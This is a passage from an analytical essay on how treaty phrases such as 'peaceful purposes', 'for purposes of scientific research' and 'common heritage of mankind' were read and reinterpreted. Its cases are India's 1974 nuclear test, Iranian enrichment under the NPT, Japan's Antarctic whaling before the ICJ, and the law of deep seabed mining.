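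The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also recognised peaceful nuclear explosions as a category. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". In return, under Article V, they are to receive the potential benefits of "peaceful applications of nuclear explosions" at a low price that excludes research costs. They could therefore have a canal dug with nuclear explosives, but only the five states that had tested before 1967 could own the explosives.

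India objected to this arrangement during the negotiations. Its diplomats treated peaceful explosions as part of an unrestricted right to all peaceful uses of nuclear energy, according to *NPT@50*, an account from the Indian defence research institute IDSA. They called American proposals to sell explosion services "atomic apartheid", and India never joined the treaty.

The NPT's wording gives some support to India's reading of its older promises, because the drafters would have had less reason to add "other nuclear explosive devices" to their ban if "peaceful purposes" had plainly excluded explosions. They may only have been spelling out what most governments already thought, but the treaty's wording did not bind India, which stayed outside it.

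### Warnings and replies

Canadian inspectors who visited CIRUS in June 1968 were unsettled by the data. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), drawing on declassified documents, reported that they told American diplomats India had irradiated some fuel lightly enough to produce weapons-grade plutonium and could make up to 12 kilograms a year.

American officials decided that they had to state their reading of "peaceful purposes" to India. *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), a State Department telegram about the Indian government's plans for peaceful nuclear explosives, explains that India might otherwise adopt its own interpretation, use plutonium made with American help, and then fault the United States for having kept silent. Stating the American reading was a sensible legal precaution after the Preah Vihear ruling.

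On 16 November 1970, American officials gave India's atomic energy commission a note stating that the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives was "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons". The United States would therefore not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as peaceful, whatever the explosive's purpose. Sisco (1972) attached the note to a briefing for a White House review, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*.

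The Indian government replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Indian representatives also told the Americans that using explosives to build canals or reservoirs would not violate the promise.

The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) recounts that Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device. Trudeau also wrote to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1971. She answered that neither government could change the obligations alone, and saw no need to interpret the agreements for a "hypothetical contingency".

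This exchange prevented either side's silence from counting as consent, but it left both readings in place with nobody to choose between them. In February 1972 State Department analysts predicted that India would call a test consistent with its agreements. The legal annex to Sisco's briefing shows that the department could do little about it. Its main sanction was to withhold enriched uranium from Tarapur, an American-built power station, but India might then refuse to pay the 88 million dollars it owed for the station and its fuel.

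In 1963, India had also promised to use the Tarapur power station "solely for peaceful purposes", under an agreement that included inspections. The annex's drafters expected plutonium for an explosion to come from CIRUS, which was not inspected, and American officials later concluded that the plutonium almost certainly had come from there. The contrast suggests that inspection mattered more than the phrase, although Tarapur was also new and had produced little plutonium.

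### The test of 18 May 1974

Two hours after India exploded a nuclear device more than 100 metres under the Rajasthan desert, its foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the American chargé d'affaires that the experiment was for uses such as mining and earth moving, and that India remained "absolutely committed" against military uses. According to Schneider's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, the chargé replied that Washington did not believe anyone could tell peaceful nuclear explosions from military ones.

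In a second cable that day, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) reviewed whether India had deceived anyone. In May 1973 Gandhi had spoken openly of studying nuclear explosives, and Schneider concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." Schneider also acknowledged that India had never accepted the American interpretation.

Canada immediately suspended nuclear cooperation and all aid except food and fertiliser. Ministers spoke of betrayal, but Rubinoff judges that India had broken no agreement with Ottawa. Officials spent two years looking for a way to resume cooperation and reached a draft agreement. Trudeau supported it, but his foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, led the opposition in cabinet. Canada ended nuclear cooperation in 1976.

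The American reaction was milder. In late May, the State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group* placed Washington's public position between the silence of the Soviet Union and China and the condemnation of Canada and Japan. One option it listed was limited cooperation with India on peaceful explosions to gain some influence over the programme. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (August 1974), an official urged the government to raise CIRUS with India, since the 1970 note had warned against exactly this use, but to wait until talks about Tarapur had finished.

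In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited the size of underground weapons tests and left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. Indian newspapers took this as support for their government's distinction between peaceful explosions and weapons tests. The State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* answered that a state without nuclear weapons could not learn to make peaceful explosions without acquiring a device that would work as a weapon. For states that already had advanced weapons, it said, inspectors could check that a project was not a disguised weapons test.

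This is a good technical argument, but it makes the meaning of "peaceful" depend on who sets off the explosion, which the 1956 wording does not. India's reading was therefore legally defensible, though it is harder to defend as a description of India's aims. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work on the device, told an Indian news agency in 1997 that it had been a bomb.

Whether this was drift depends on what the parties understood in 1956. India's interpretation moved towards what it wanted, and no independent body approved it. But Plowshare had not begun when India made its promises, so the evidence that "peaceful purposes" already excluded explosions is weak. India may have settled an open question in its own favour.

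### Naming the device

The suppliers responded by changing the text. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union and a non-member of the NPT, France, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines, which 15 governments had accepted by the time they were published in 1978, members should export listed nuclear items only after the buyer's government gives assurances "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device". Buyers must also accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, on what they receive.

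Later agreements also address nuclear explosives explicitly. Canada's agreement with Argentina, which had long claimed a right to peaceful explosions, refers to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", according to the Government of Canada. The 2007 agreement between the United States and India excludes research on any nuclear explosive device from its definition of peaceful purposes. Canada's agreement with India, signed in 2010, covers "peaceful and non-explosive purposes".

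The dispute under the old clause was over why India wanted an explosion, and the Indian government could always give a civilian reason. A buyer that makes a nuclear explosive is in breach of the new clause even if it sincerely intends to dig a canal with it. Inspectors also have something to measure, because they account for nuclear material by weight and can ask where missing plutonium went.

The NPT's wording still leaves some room for argument. In 1975, the United States declared that laboratory fusion experiments, which use lasers to set off tiny contained explosions, did not involve nuclear explosive devices under the treaty. The wording has also faced less pressure than "peaceful purposes" did. Plowshare ended in the 1970s, partly because people did not want radioactive gas or craters, and few governments have since had a plausible civilian project to justify a nuclear explosive.

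Suppliers strained relations with their customers to obtain the new wording. In 1977 Canada stopped uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan, close allies with no part in the Indian test, until they accepted stricter terms. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 imposed tough new conditions on exports, as Congressional Digest's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* notes, and Washington then applied them to existing customers. India's foreign minister told the Parliament of India (1981) that this breached the 1963 Tarapur agreement, which had promised fuel for its full 30-year term. Frontline's *Kissinger and Indias Bomb* (2009) describes the United States as having "reneged" on the supply. Many developing countries saw the suppliers as a cartel, since the NPT promises its parties the fullest possible exchange of peaceful technology.

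The suppliers also could not recover what they had already sold. CIRUS ran until 2010, and India kept the plutonium. India also built more reactors that were not open to inspection, and in 1998 it tested what it openly called weapons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against exporting to countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, though the ban on using imports for explosives remained. Fifty-one years after India's 1974 test, Canada and India announced a uranium contract worth 2.6 billion Canadian dollars, The Tribune reported.

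### The "inalienable right" in Article IV

The NPT still uses the vague phrase "peaceful purposes". Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of its parties to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", in conformity with Articles I and II. Article II is the promise not to acquire nuclear explosive devices. The main dispute is over uranium enrichment, which increases the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and weapons need about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

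Iran and many other countries hold that the right in Article IV includes enrichment, because "production" of nuclear energy includes making its fuel and no article forbids it. The United States holds that Article IV creates no right to enrichment because it does not mention it, as the negotiator Wendy Sherman told the Senate in 2013. American officials add that a state that breaks its safeguards obligations cannot rely on the article.

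The record mostly supports a qualified right to enrich uranium. In 1968 William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it was under safeguards. At their review conferences in 2000 and 2010, the parties agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle, which is arguably a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons.

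But even if Iran has a right to enrich uranium, that right need not protect it in every circumstance. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005, and the UN Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment in 2006. Obligations under the UN Charter, which include complying with such orders, prevail over those in other treaties. A 2015 agreement let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent without stating whether it had a right to. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021.

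Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. European governments restored the UN sanctions that September, a step that Iran, Russia and China call invalid. In talks in February 2026, Washington still wanted Iran to give up enrichment, and Iran still claimed a right to it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month, but the war did not settle what Article IV means.

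The suppliers cannot rewrite the NPT as they rewrote their export terms, because an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states. They bargain with individual buyers instead. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to enrichment in South Korea. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but it can ask for new terms if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal from Washington.

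## "For purposes of scientific research" in the whaling convention

In 2014 the International Court of Justice decided whether Japan was killing whales in the Antarctic for science, as Japan claimed. Australia said that the hunt was commercial. No court ever ruled on whether India's 1974 explosion was peaceful.

Both relied on Article VIII of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, a 1946 treaty meant to conserve whale stocks and keep the whaling industry in business. The article, quoted in full in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (Yusuf, 2014), allows any member government to permit its nationals to "kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research". The government may limit the number of whales and set "such other conditions as the Contracting Government thinks fit". Whaling in accordance with the article is "exempt from the operation of this Convention".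 Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable and deal with the proceeds as their government directs, so they can sell the meat. The convention does not define "scientific research".

### Why the exemption mattered little at first

The drafters took the permit clause from Article 10 of a 1937 whaling agreement, reprinted in a US Marine Mammal Commission compendium of treaties. In 1946 one delegate proposed that governments consult the new International Whaling Commission before issuing a permit, but the conference did not adopt this (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, 2014).

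The negotiators risked little by wording the research exemption generously. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bennouna* (Bennouna, 2014) explains that in 1946 they wanted only to regulate commercial whaling and were not considering a ban. A government that wanted whales could take them within the ordinary catch limits, so it had little reason to call the hunt science. Several governments issued research permits over the next few decades, generally for small numbers of whales.

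In 1982 the Commission voted to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. The limits are in an annex called the Schedule, which the Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority, but an amendment does not bind a government that objects to it in time. Norway objected, never withdrew its objection, and still hunts commercially. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection in 1986, under pressure from the United States according to Owada. From then on, Article VIII was the only lawful way for the Japanese Antarctic fleet to keep whaling.

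### Japan's permit programmes

Japan's first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, began in the 1987–88 season, immediately after the moratorium took effect for Japan. The government first proposed killing 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. The programme started with 300 minke whales and no sperm whales, and the government raised the limit to about 400 minke whales in 1995. Over 18 years the programme killed more than 6,700 whales. Japan opened a second permit programme in the North Pacific in 1994 and later added species larger than the minke.

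The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (31 March 2014) contains some evidence of Japan's motive. In 1983 a Japanese official said the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". A year later a government study group recommended scientific whaling "in order to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean". Japan replied that Australia had taken these statements out of context. The Commission had justified the moratorium by the lack of good data on whale stocks and had promised to review it by 1990 on the best scientific advice, so someone had to collect the data. The two explanations could both be true, since a government that wanted to resume commercial whaling would also want evidence that the stocks could sustain it.

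JARPA II replaced the first programme in November 2005. Its stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, track how the stocks were divided, and improve the method for setting catch limits. It more than doubled the planned minke catch and added two larger species.

| Species | Planned yearly catch | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, then always below target; 103 in 2012–13 |
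| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in total over seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two seasons with a target of zero | None |

### Who could overrule Japan

The Commission's Scientific Committee has reviewed proposed permits since 1979, but it cannot block them, and when its members disagree it generally does not adopt the majority's view. In 2005, 63 of its participants refused to take part in the review of JARPA II because the Committee had not finished assessing the first programme, but Japan still issued the permits.

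Australia could sue Japan at the International Court of Justice because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, Japan under a declaration it had revised in 2007. Australia filed its case in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened. Japan argued that the case fell under an exception in Australia's declaration for disputes about exploiting contested sea areas. The judges unanimously rejected this argument because Japan claimed no waters off Antarctica, so the two countries had no boundary to dispute.

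### The reasonableness test

The Court read "thinks fit" in Article VIII as giving a government discretion to refuse a permit or choose its conditions, but not to decide conclusively what counts as research. Despite the apparently self-judging wording, the Court said that whether whaling has a scientific purpose "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

Australia then asked the judges to define "scientific research" by four criteria, taken mainly from one of its expert witnesses, Marc Mangel. Research would need a defined question, peer review and no harm to the whale stock, and scientists could kill whales only if no other method would work. The Court thought these criteria described one expert's view of good research and were not an interpretation of the treaty. It also declined to write its own definition.

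Australia had also cited Commission resolutions that discouraged killing whales for research, arguing that they were subsequent agreements or practice under the Vienna Convention. The Court disagreed because Japan had not supported many of them. The resolutions still had an indirect effect, because Japan accepted that it had to give them due regard and could not show that it had done so.

The Court focused on the words "for purposes of", because a programme can involve research and still kill whales for some other reason. It asked whether a programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives", considering matters such as the number of whales killed, how scientists chose that number, and what they published. It took Japan's aims as given, without judging their scientific importance. Officials could have other motives and a programme could sell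 the meat, but the research aims alone had to justify the scale of the killing, so a government could not kill extra whales to fund the research.

### Where the numbers failed

The Court accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific research and that killing some whales for it was not unreasonable, since researchers cannot examine stomach contents or internal organs any other way. But when a judge asked what studies of non-lethal methods Japan had done before setting its targets, Japan produced a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement in the Scientific Committee and an unpublished 2007 paper. The paper was written two years after JARPA II began, was about the first programme, and called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover costs.

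The size of the minke target was harder to judge because it depended on how small a change the researchers wanted to detect and how quickly. To detect a yearly fall of 1.5 per cent in the pregnancy rate, starting from 90 per cent, they needed 663 whales a year over six years but only 87 a year over twelve. Detecting a yearly fall of 2 per cent over six years would take 348 a year. The research plan seldom explained such choices, and they consistently led to a total of about 850. The judges thought this supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had picked the total first.

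The plan used a six-year research period for minke whales and a twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales, although it was supposed to study competition among all three. Japan calculated that researchers needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to measure one important trend, but the target was 50 of each. The main ship could not haul larger fin whales aboard, which made random sampling impossible.

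Japan blamed its small catches partly on a fire aboard ship and on sabotage by the campaign group Sea Shepherd. The Court found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but noted that the minke catch had fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited. Japan also argued that it could still get useful results from fewer whales, which weakened its case for needing 850. Nor had it revised its aims or targets.

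By 2014 the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. It also listed conference presentations and papers for the Scientific Committee, but most of those papers were cruise reports.

The judges held by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits were not "for purposes of scientific research" and that Japan had therefore broken the moratorium. They ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under that programme. They did not decide whether the hunt was commercial, because they reasoned that the moratorium covers all whaling except research under Article VIII and aboriginal subsistence whaling.

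### The dissenters' objection

The four dissenters mainly objected that the Court had assessed the quality of Japan's science instead of identifying Japan's purpose. Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham*, argued that "for purposes of" refers to a state's actual aims. On his reading, a badly designed study is still a study, and the Court should presume good faith unless there is strong evidence against it. He thought the majority had put the burden of proof on Japan and then counted each gap in its explanations against it, although "doubts are not proof". Yusuf found it paradoxical that a programme could be scientific research without being for purposes of scientific research.

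The paradox is easier to resolve than Yusuf suggested. If a laboratory needs 100 samples and orders 850, its project is research, but research does not explain the other 750. Abraham accepted this in principle and would have ruled against Japan if the target had been "manifestly excessive". He and the majority disagreed over how clear the excess must be and who has to explain the number. Asking Japan to explain seems fair, because only Japan knew how it had chosen 850. But Abraham was right that the majority never established how many whales the research did need. Japan's expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, had testified that the minke target was about the right size, though he called the six-year period arbitrary and thought that funding had influenced the figures.

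Owada also complained that the majority had misstated what Japan conceded. Late in the hearings, Japan had accepted a test of whether a state's decision was "objectively reasonable". Owada took this to mean whether a state could reasonably regard the programme as research. Japan had not agreed that judges could review every detail of the design.

The dissenters disagreed among themselves about whether the convention had changed. Yusuf thought the Court should have asked whether the Commission's turn towards conservation had narrowed the right to issue permits. Owada called a similar argument from Australia and New Zealand an attempt to "change the rules of the game". The Court's majority mostly sided with Owada, holding that the Commission's votes could emphasise conservation or whaling but could not alter the treaty's object and purpose. The Court therefore did not let either side change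 the exemption's meaning alone, whether Japan by widening it to support a fleet or the Commission's majority by narrowing it through resolutions.

### After the judgment

Japan said it would comply. It cancelled the lethal part of its next Antarctic season and sent ships only to count and observe whales. In November 2014 it proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, which dropped fin and humpback whales and set a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. Japan explained its numbers at greater length and promised to study non-lethal methods. An expert panel convened by the Commission was not persuaded that the researchers needed to kill whales. Japan went ahead and killed 333 whales in each of the next four seasons.

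It is uncertain whether NEWREP-A would have passed the Court's test. The judges had not ordered Japan to stop all research whaling, saying only that they expected it to take account of their reasoning. In October 2015, before the new programme's first hunt, Japan changed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on, or the management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea. This prevented Australia from bringing the same kind of case again. Australia could perhaps have sued under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but no state did.

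The convention on trade in endangered species also put pressure on the North Pacific hunt, which the 2014 judgment had not covered. The treaty forbids governments to bring certain animals in from the high seas for "primarily commercial purposes". In October 2018 its standing committee found that Japan was breaking this rule by landing sei whales and selling the meat. The committee did not have to decide whether the hunt was also scientific. Japan agreed to stop issuing the certificates that allowed the landings.

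In September 2018 the Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal that would have opened the way to commercial whaling. Japan announced in December that it would leave the convention, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. The next day its whalers began hunting commercially in Japanese waters. They stopped going to the Antarctic, where Japan could no longer rely on Article VIII.

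Japan's use of the permit clause between 1987 and 2014 largely fits the working test for drift. The government used a minor exemption to keep a whole whaling fleet operating, as it had planned, and no independent body approved this. The weakness in this diagnosis is that the 1946 text let the permitting government decide how many whales could be taken, and no court ruled on the first programme.

It is hard to say how many whales the judgment saved. The new target was well under half the old one but more than three times the fleet's 2012–13 catch. Demand for whale meat had been falling for years, and the Antarctic hunt depended on subsidies, so Japan might have given it up anyway. The judgment did make research a poor pretext for a hunt of any size, because the government now had to defend each catch target in public. Since leaving the convention, Japan has called its whaling commercial and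 set its own quotas, which have included fin whales since 2024.

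## "Common heritage of mankind" on the deep seabed

Under the whaling convention, each government issued its own research permits. On the deep seabed, an international body has been responsible for issuing permits since 1994, under a treaty that calls the seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". The United States never joined the treaty, and its government is now considering issuing its own permits.

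Most interest in the deep seabed is in nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, scattered over the floor of the Pacific. A 1965 book by the American engineer John Mero estimated how much metal they held, and many readers concluded that mining was only a few years away. In July 1966 President Lyndon Johnson warned against "a new form of colonial competition" for the ocean floor and said that the seabed must remain the legacy of all human beings.

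### Pardo's speech and the 1970 declaration

In a speech to the General Assembly's First Committee on 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Assembly to declare the seabed "a common heritage of mankind", which states should use only for peaceful purposes and for the benefit of all. According to *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002), he feared that a few technically advanced countries would come to dominate the seabed and put weapons there. He proposed that a new agency control it, "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries". He did not want the UN itself to do this because he thought countries able to mine would never accept a body in which small states had the same vote as the United States or the Soviet Union.

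Before Pardo's speech, the Thai president of the UN's 1958 conference on the law of the sea had applied the phrase "common heritage of mankind" to the sea in general. In 1969, some delegations to the committee studying Pardo's proposal objected that the phrase was "devoid of legal content".

The General Assembly adopted a Declaration of Principles on 17 December 1970, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. It proclaims the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, the common heritage of mankind, but does not define the phrase. It also bars anyone from claiming rights there that are incompatible with "the international regime to be established". The United States voted in favour. Earlier that year, President Richard Nixon had proposed a treaty that would treat these resources as common heritage and use royalties from them to help developing countries.

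### Five elements in the phrase

Lawyers usually read five elements into "common heritage". The least disputed is that nobody may appropriate the seabed, either as sovereign territory or as property. Negotiators also agreed easily on peaceful use, because they left open whether it excluded all military activity, a question also left unsettled for the Moon. International management means that a common institution decides who may mine and on what terms. Benefit sharing means that countries that do no mining still gain from it. Most of the conflict since 1970 has been over management and benefits.

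Care for future generations has the least support in the text. Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gave the phrase legal force, does not mention future generations. The idea rests on the ordinary sense of "heritage" as something people pass on, and on the convention's duty to protect the marine environment from mining. This concern has become more important as scientists have learned how slowly life on the deep seabed recovers from disturbance. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause on mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) on the annual meetings of the International Seabed Authority.

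### Was mining free until a treaty restricted it?

In December 1969, a year before the Declaration, the General Assembly resolved that states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the deep seabed until an international regime existed. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and most industrialised states opposed it. The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, later argued that the Declaration had the same effect. In its view, the common heritage principle meant that the freedom of the high seas no longer covered the seabed, so a state that licensed mining on its own would break international law. The Soviet Union and China also opposed the American position.

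The US government replied that seabed mining was a reasonable use of the high seas and was "presently permitted under international law". It had voted for the Declaration but denied that the Declaration had a "moratorium effect".

Each reading served its supporters' interests. American companies were among the few with the technology to mine the seabed, and a moratorium would have left them waiting for a treaty that the developing countries could delay. The Group of 77 wanted a place in the new industry, and some of its members, such as Zambia and Zaire, depended on exports of copper and cobalt, which nodule mining might make cheaper. Canada, a large nickel producer, also wanted limits on seabed output, so the split was not purely between rich and poor.

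The American argument was defensible in the 1970s. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, the Declaration referred to a regime that did not yet exist, and the 1958 convention on the high seas contains an open-ended list of freedoms. Its weakness is that mining, unlike fishing or navigation, requires exclusive rights. A company will not invest heavily in a site that a rival can enter, and freedom of the high seas gives nobody the power to grant exclusive rights against the rest of the world. A committee at a 1965 White House conference had already concluded that miners must have exclusive areas, that allocating them was a matter for international law, and that a UN agency would be the best body to do it.

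Congress wrote the government's reading into the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. In the act's findings, Congress stated that the United States had supported the 1970 Declaration expecting a later treaty to define the common heritage principle legally. It also described seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The act disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed and authorises the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies until a treaty takes effect for the United States.

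Congress also provided for a kind of benefit-sharing. Miners were to pay a tax of 0.75 per cent of the metals' market value (formally, 3.75 per cent of an imputed value set at a fifth of market value). The money would go into a fund from which the United States could meet its obligations under a future treaty. No one had mined by the time the tax lapsed in 1990.

### The machinery of Part XI

The 1982 convention gives mankind as a whole all rights to the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls the "Area". The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. All parties to the convention sit in its Assembly, and 36 of them form a Council that supervises mining. The original text also allowed the Authority itself to mine, through an arm called the Enterprise.

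A company or state that wanted a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would license one half and reserve the other for the Enterprise or developing countries, so they would get a surveyed site without paying for the survey. Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half through loan guarantees. Companies had to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market.

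To protect producers on land, the convention set a ceiling on seabed nickel production for up to 25 years. Roughly, seabed miners could together supply all the growth in world consumption during the five years before production began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If annual consumption rose by 100,000 tonnes over those five years and by another 50,000 after that, the ceiling would be 130,000 tonnes a year. The Enterprise had first claim on 38,000 tonnes a year.

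Each contractor owed a fixed fee of 1 million dollars a year until production started. After that it could choose to pay either 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent thereafter, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits. The Authority would distribute the money left after covering its own costs, with particular regard to developing countries.

In 1982, "benefit" meant taking part in the industry as well as receiving money from it. The Reagan administration objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology, the voting rules, and a review conference at which three-quarters of the members could eventually impose a new mining system on the rest. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. Britain and West Germany also stayed out,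 mainly because of Part XI.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By 1990 the Soviet bloc had collapsed, many developing countries were turning to market policies, and metal prices were too low to justify mining the seabed. The UN Secretary-General began informal talks on Part XI. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when the convention received its sixtieth ratification and was due to enter into force a year later with hardly any industrialised members to pay for it.

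The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on implementing Part XI in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Its preamble, printed in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), reaffirms that the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. It also notes "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches". Where the Agreement and Part XI conflict, the Agreement prevails.

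| Subject | Position after 1994 |
|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members have no duty to finance it. Its first operations must be joint ventures, and the Authority's secretariat does its work until then. |
| Technology | No compulsory sale. The Enterprise and developing countries look to the open market or joint ventures, and the Authority may ask contractors for help. |
| Production | No ceiling. World trade rules limit subsidies. |
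| Payments | No fixed rates and no yearly million dollars before production. Charges must be in the range that miners on land pay. |
| Producers on land | Assistance out of the Authority's surplus income, in place of a compensation scheme. |
| Voting | The Council decides by two-thirds if consensus fails, but a majority in any of its four chambers can block a decision. Two chambers of industrial interests have four seats each, so three states are enough. |
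| American seat | A permanent place on the Council for the country that had the largest economy in 1994, if it joins. |
| Review | No power for three-quarters of the members to impose a new system on the rest. |

Some of the original system survived. The Authority still controls access to the Area, companies must still hand over reserved areas, and the duty to share the proceeds and the ban on claims to the seabed remain.

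This Agreement amended the convention in substance, though the negotiators called it an agreement on "implementation". They avoided the convention's own amendment procedure and made consent easy. Any state that later ratified the convention also accepted the Agreement. A state that had already ratified the convention and then signed the Agreement was bound after twelve months unless it refused in writing. More than a dozen early members have never formally accepted the Agreement, but they take part in the Authority under its rules.

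Supporters say the Agreement rescued the regime. Nandan and colleagues credit it with removing the most troublesome parts of Part XI and protecting every group's interests in the Council. Nandan had a personal stake, since he had argued the Group of 77's case against unilateral mining in 1978, chaired the group that negotiated the Agreement, and then became the Authority's first Secretary-General. But the membership figures support him. Almost every industrialised country joined within a few years, and the Authority's members now include 172 states and the European Union.

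Others argue that the phrase survived but lost most of its content. The Indian jurist R. P. Anand subtitled his 1997 article on the common heritage "Mutilation of an Ideal". On this view, developing countries had traded the freedom of the seas for a share in a new industry, then lost that share in 1994. The best evidence for this is the Enterprise, which more than thirty years later has an interim director-general but no mine.

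Both judgements are partly right, because they concern different things. The Agreement preserved international management, but it narrowed benefit-sharing from participation in the industry to a claim on its revenue. It is hard to say how much was lost, because a 1982 regime with few industrialised members might have had no mining, and so no benefits to share. The Agreement also failed to secure lasting US membership, which was a main goal. The United States signed it and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998, but the Senate has never consented to ratification.

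Governments changed the obligations openly and in writing, and developing countries could have refused, despite the drawbacks, so this was not drift. But a reader who checked only the purpose clause would have noticed no change.

### Unfinished rules

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to a campaign group's press release, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has never authorised commercial mining, because it has not finished the rules for it. Delegates meeting in July 2026 were working on the third version of a consolidated text. Negotiations will probably continue into 2027, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), by researchers at RIFS, a German institute, who follow the talks.

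Money is one of the obstacles. Some delegates worry that royalties will be too small to leave much to share, especially if the Authority must also help countries that lose income from mines on land. Others doubt that anyone can put a price on damage to ecosystems that scientists barely understand.

The reserved areas have also worked differently from how their inventors imagined. Two of the contracts in them belong to Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), subsidiaries of the Canadian business The Metals Company that are sponsored by the governments of Nauru and Tonga. The arrangement does benefit these two small developing countries, which expect payments and jobs. But a foreign company holds the sites, and delegates are still arguing about what "effective control" by a sponsoring state means, which neither the convention nor the Agreement defines.

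In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 Agreement that gives the Council two years to finish the rules once a member's company intends to apply for a mining contract. The deadline passed in July 2023. The Council must still consider any application it receives, though members disagree over whether it would have to approve one.

### American licences

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply for permission under the 1980 act. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, answered that any unilateral action "would constitute a violation of international law". On 24 April President Donald Trump directed officials by executive order to speed up licences for mining beyond national jurisdiction, and TMC USA applied within days.

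The US government's reading of "common heritage" has hardly changed in fifty years. It treats the phrase as a principle that could restrict Americans only once a treaty defined it, and the United States has not joined the treaty that did so. The 2025 order asked officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible, which implies that the government might share proceeds as a matter of policy, on terms it chose.

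The Metals Company takes much the same position. It argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, that the Authority has no exclusive mandate over countries outside the convention, and that the Authority broke its treaty duties by failing to finish the rules. The last argument has some merit, but it fits awkwardly with the first because the company has held contracts under the common heritage regime for years through NORI and TOML.

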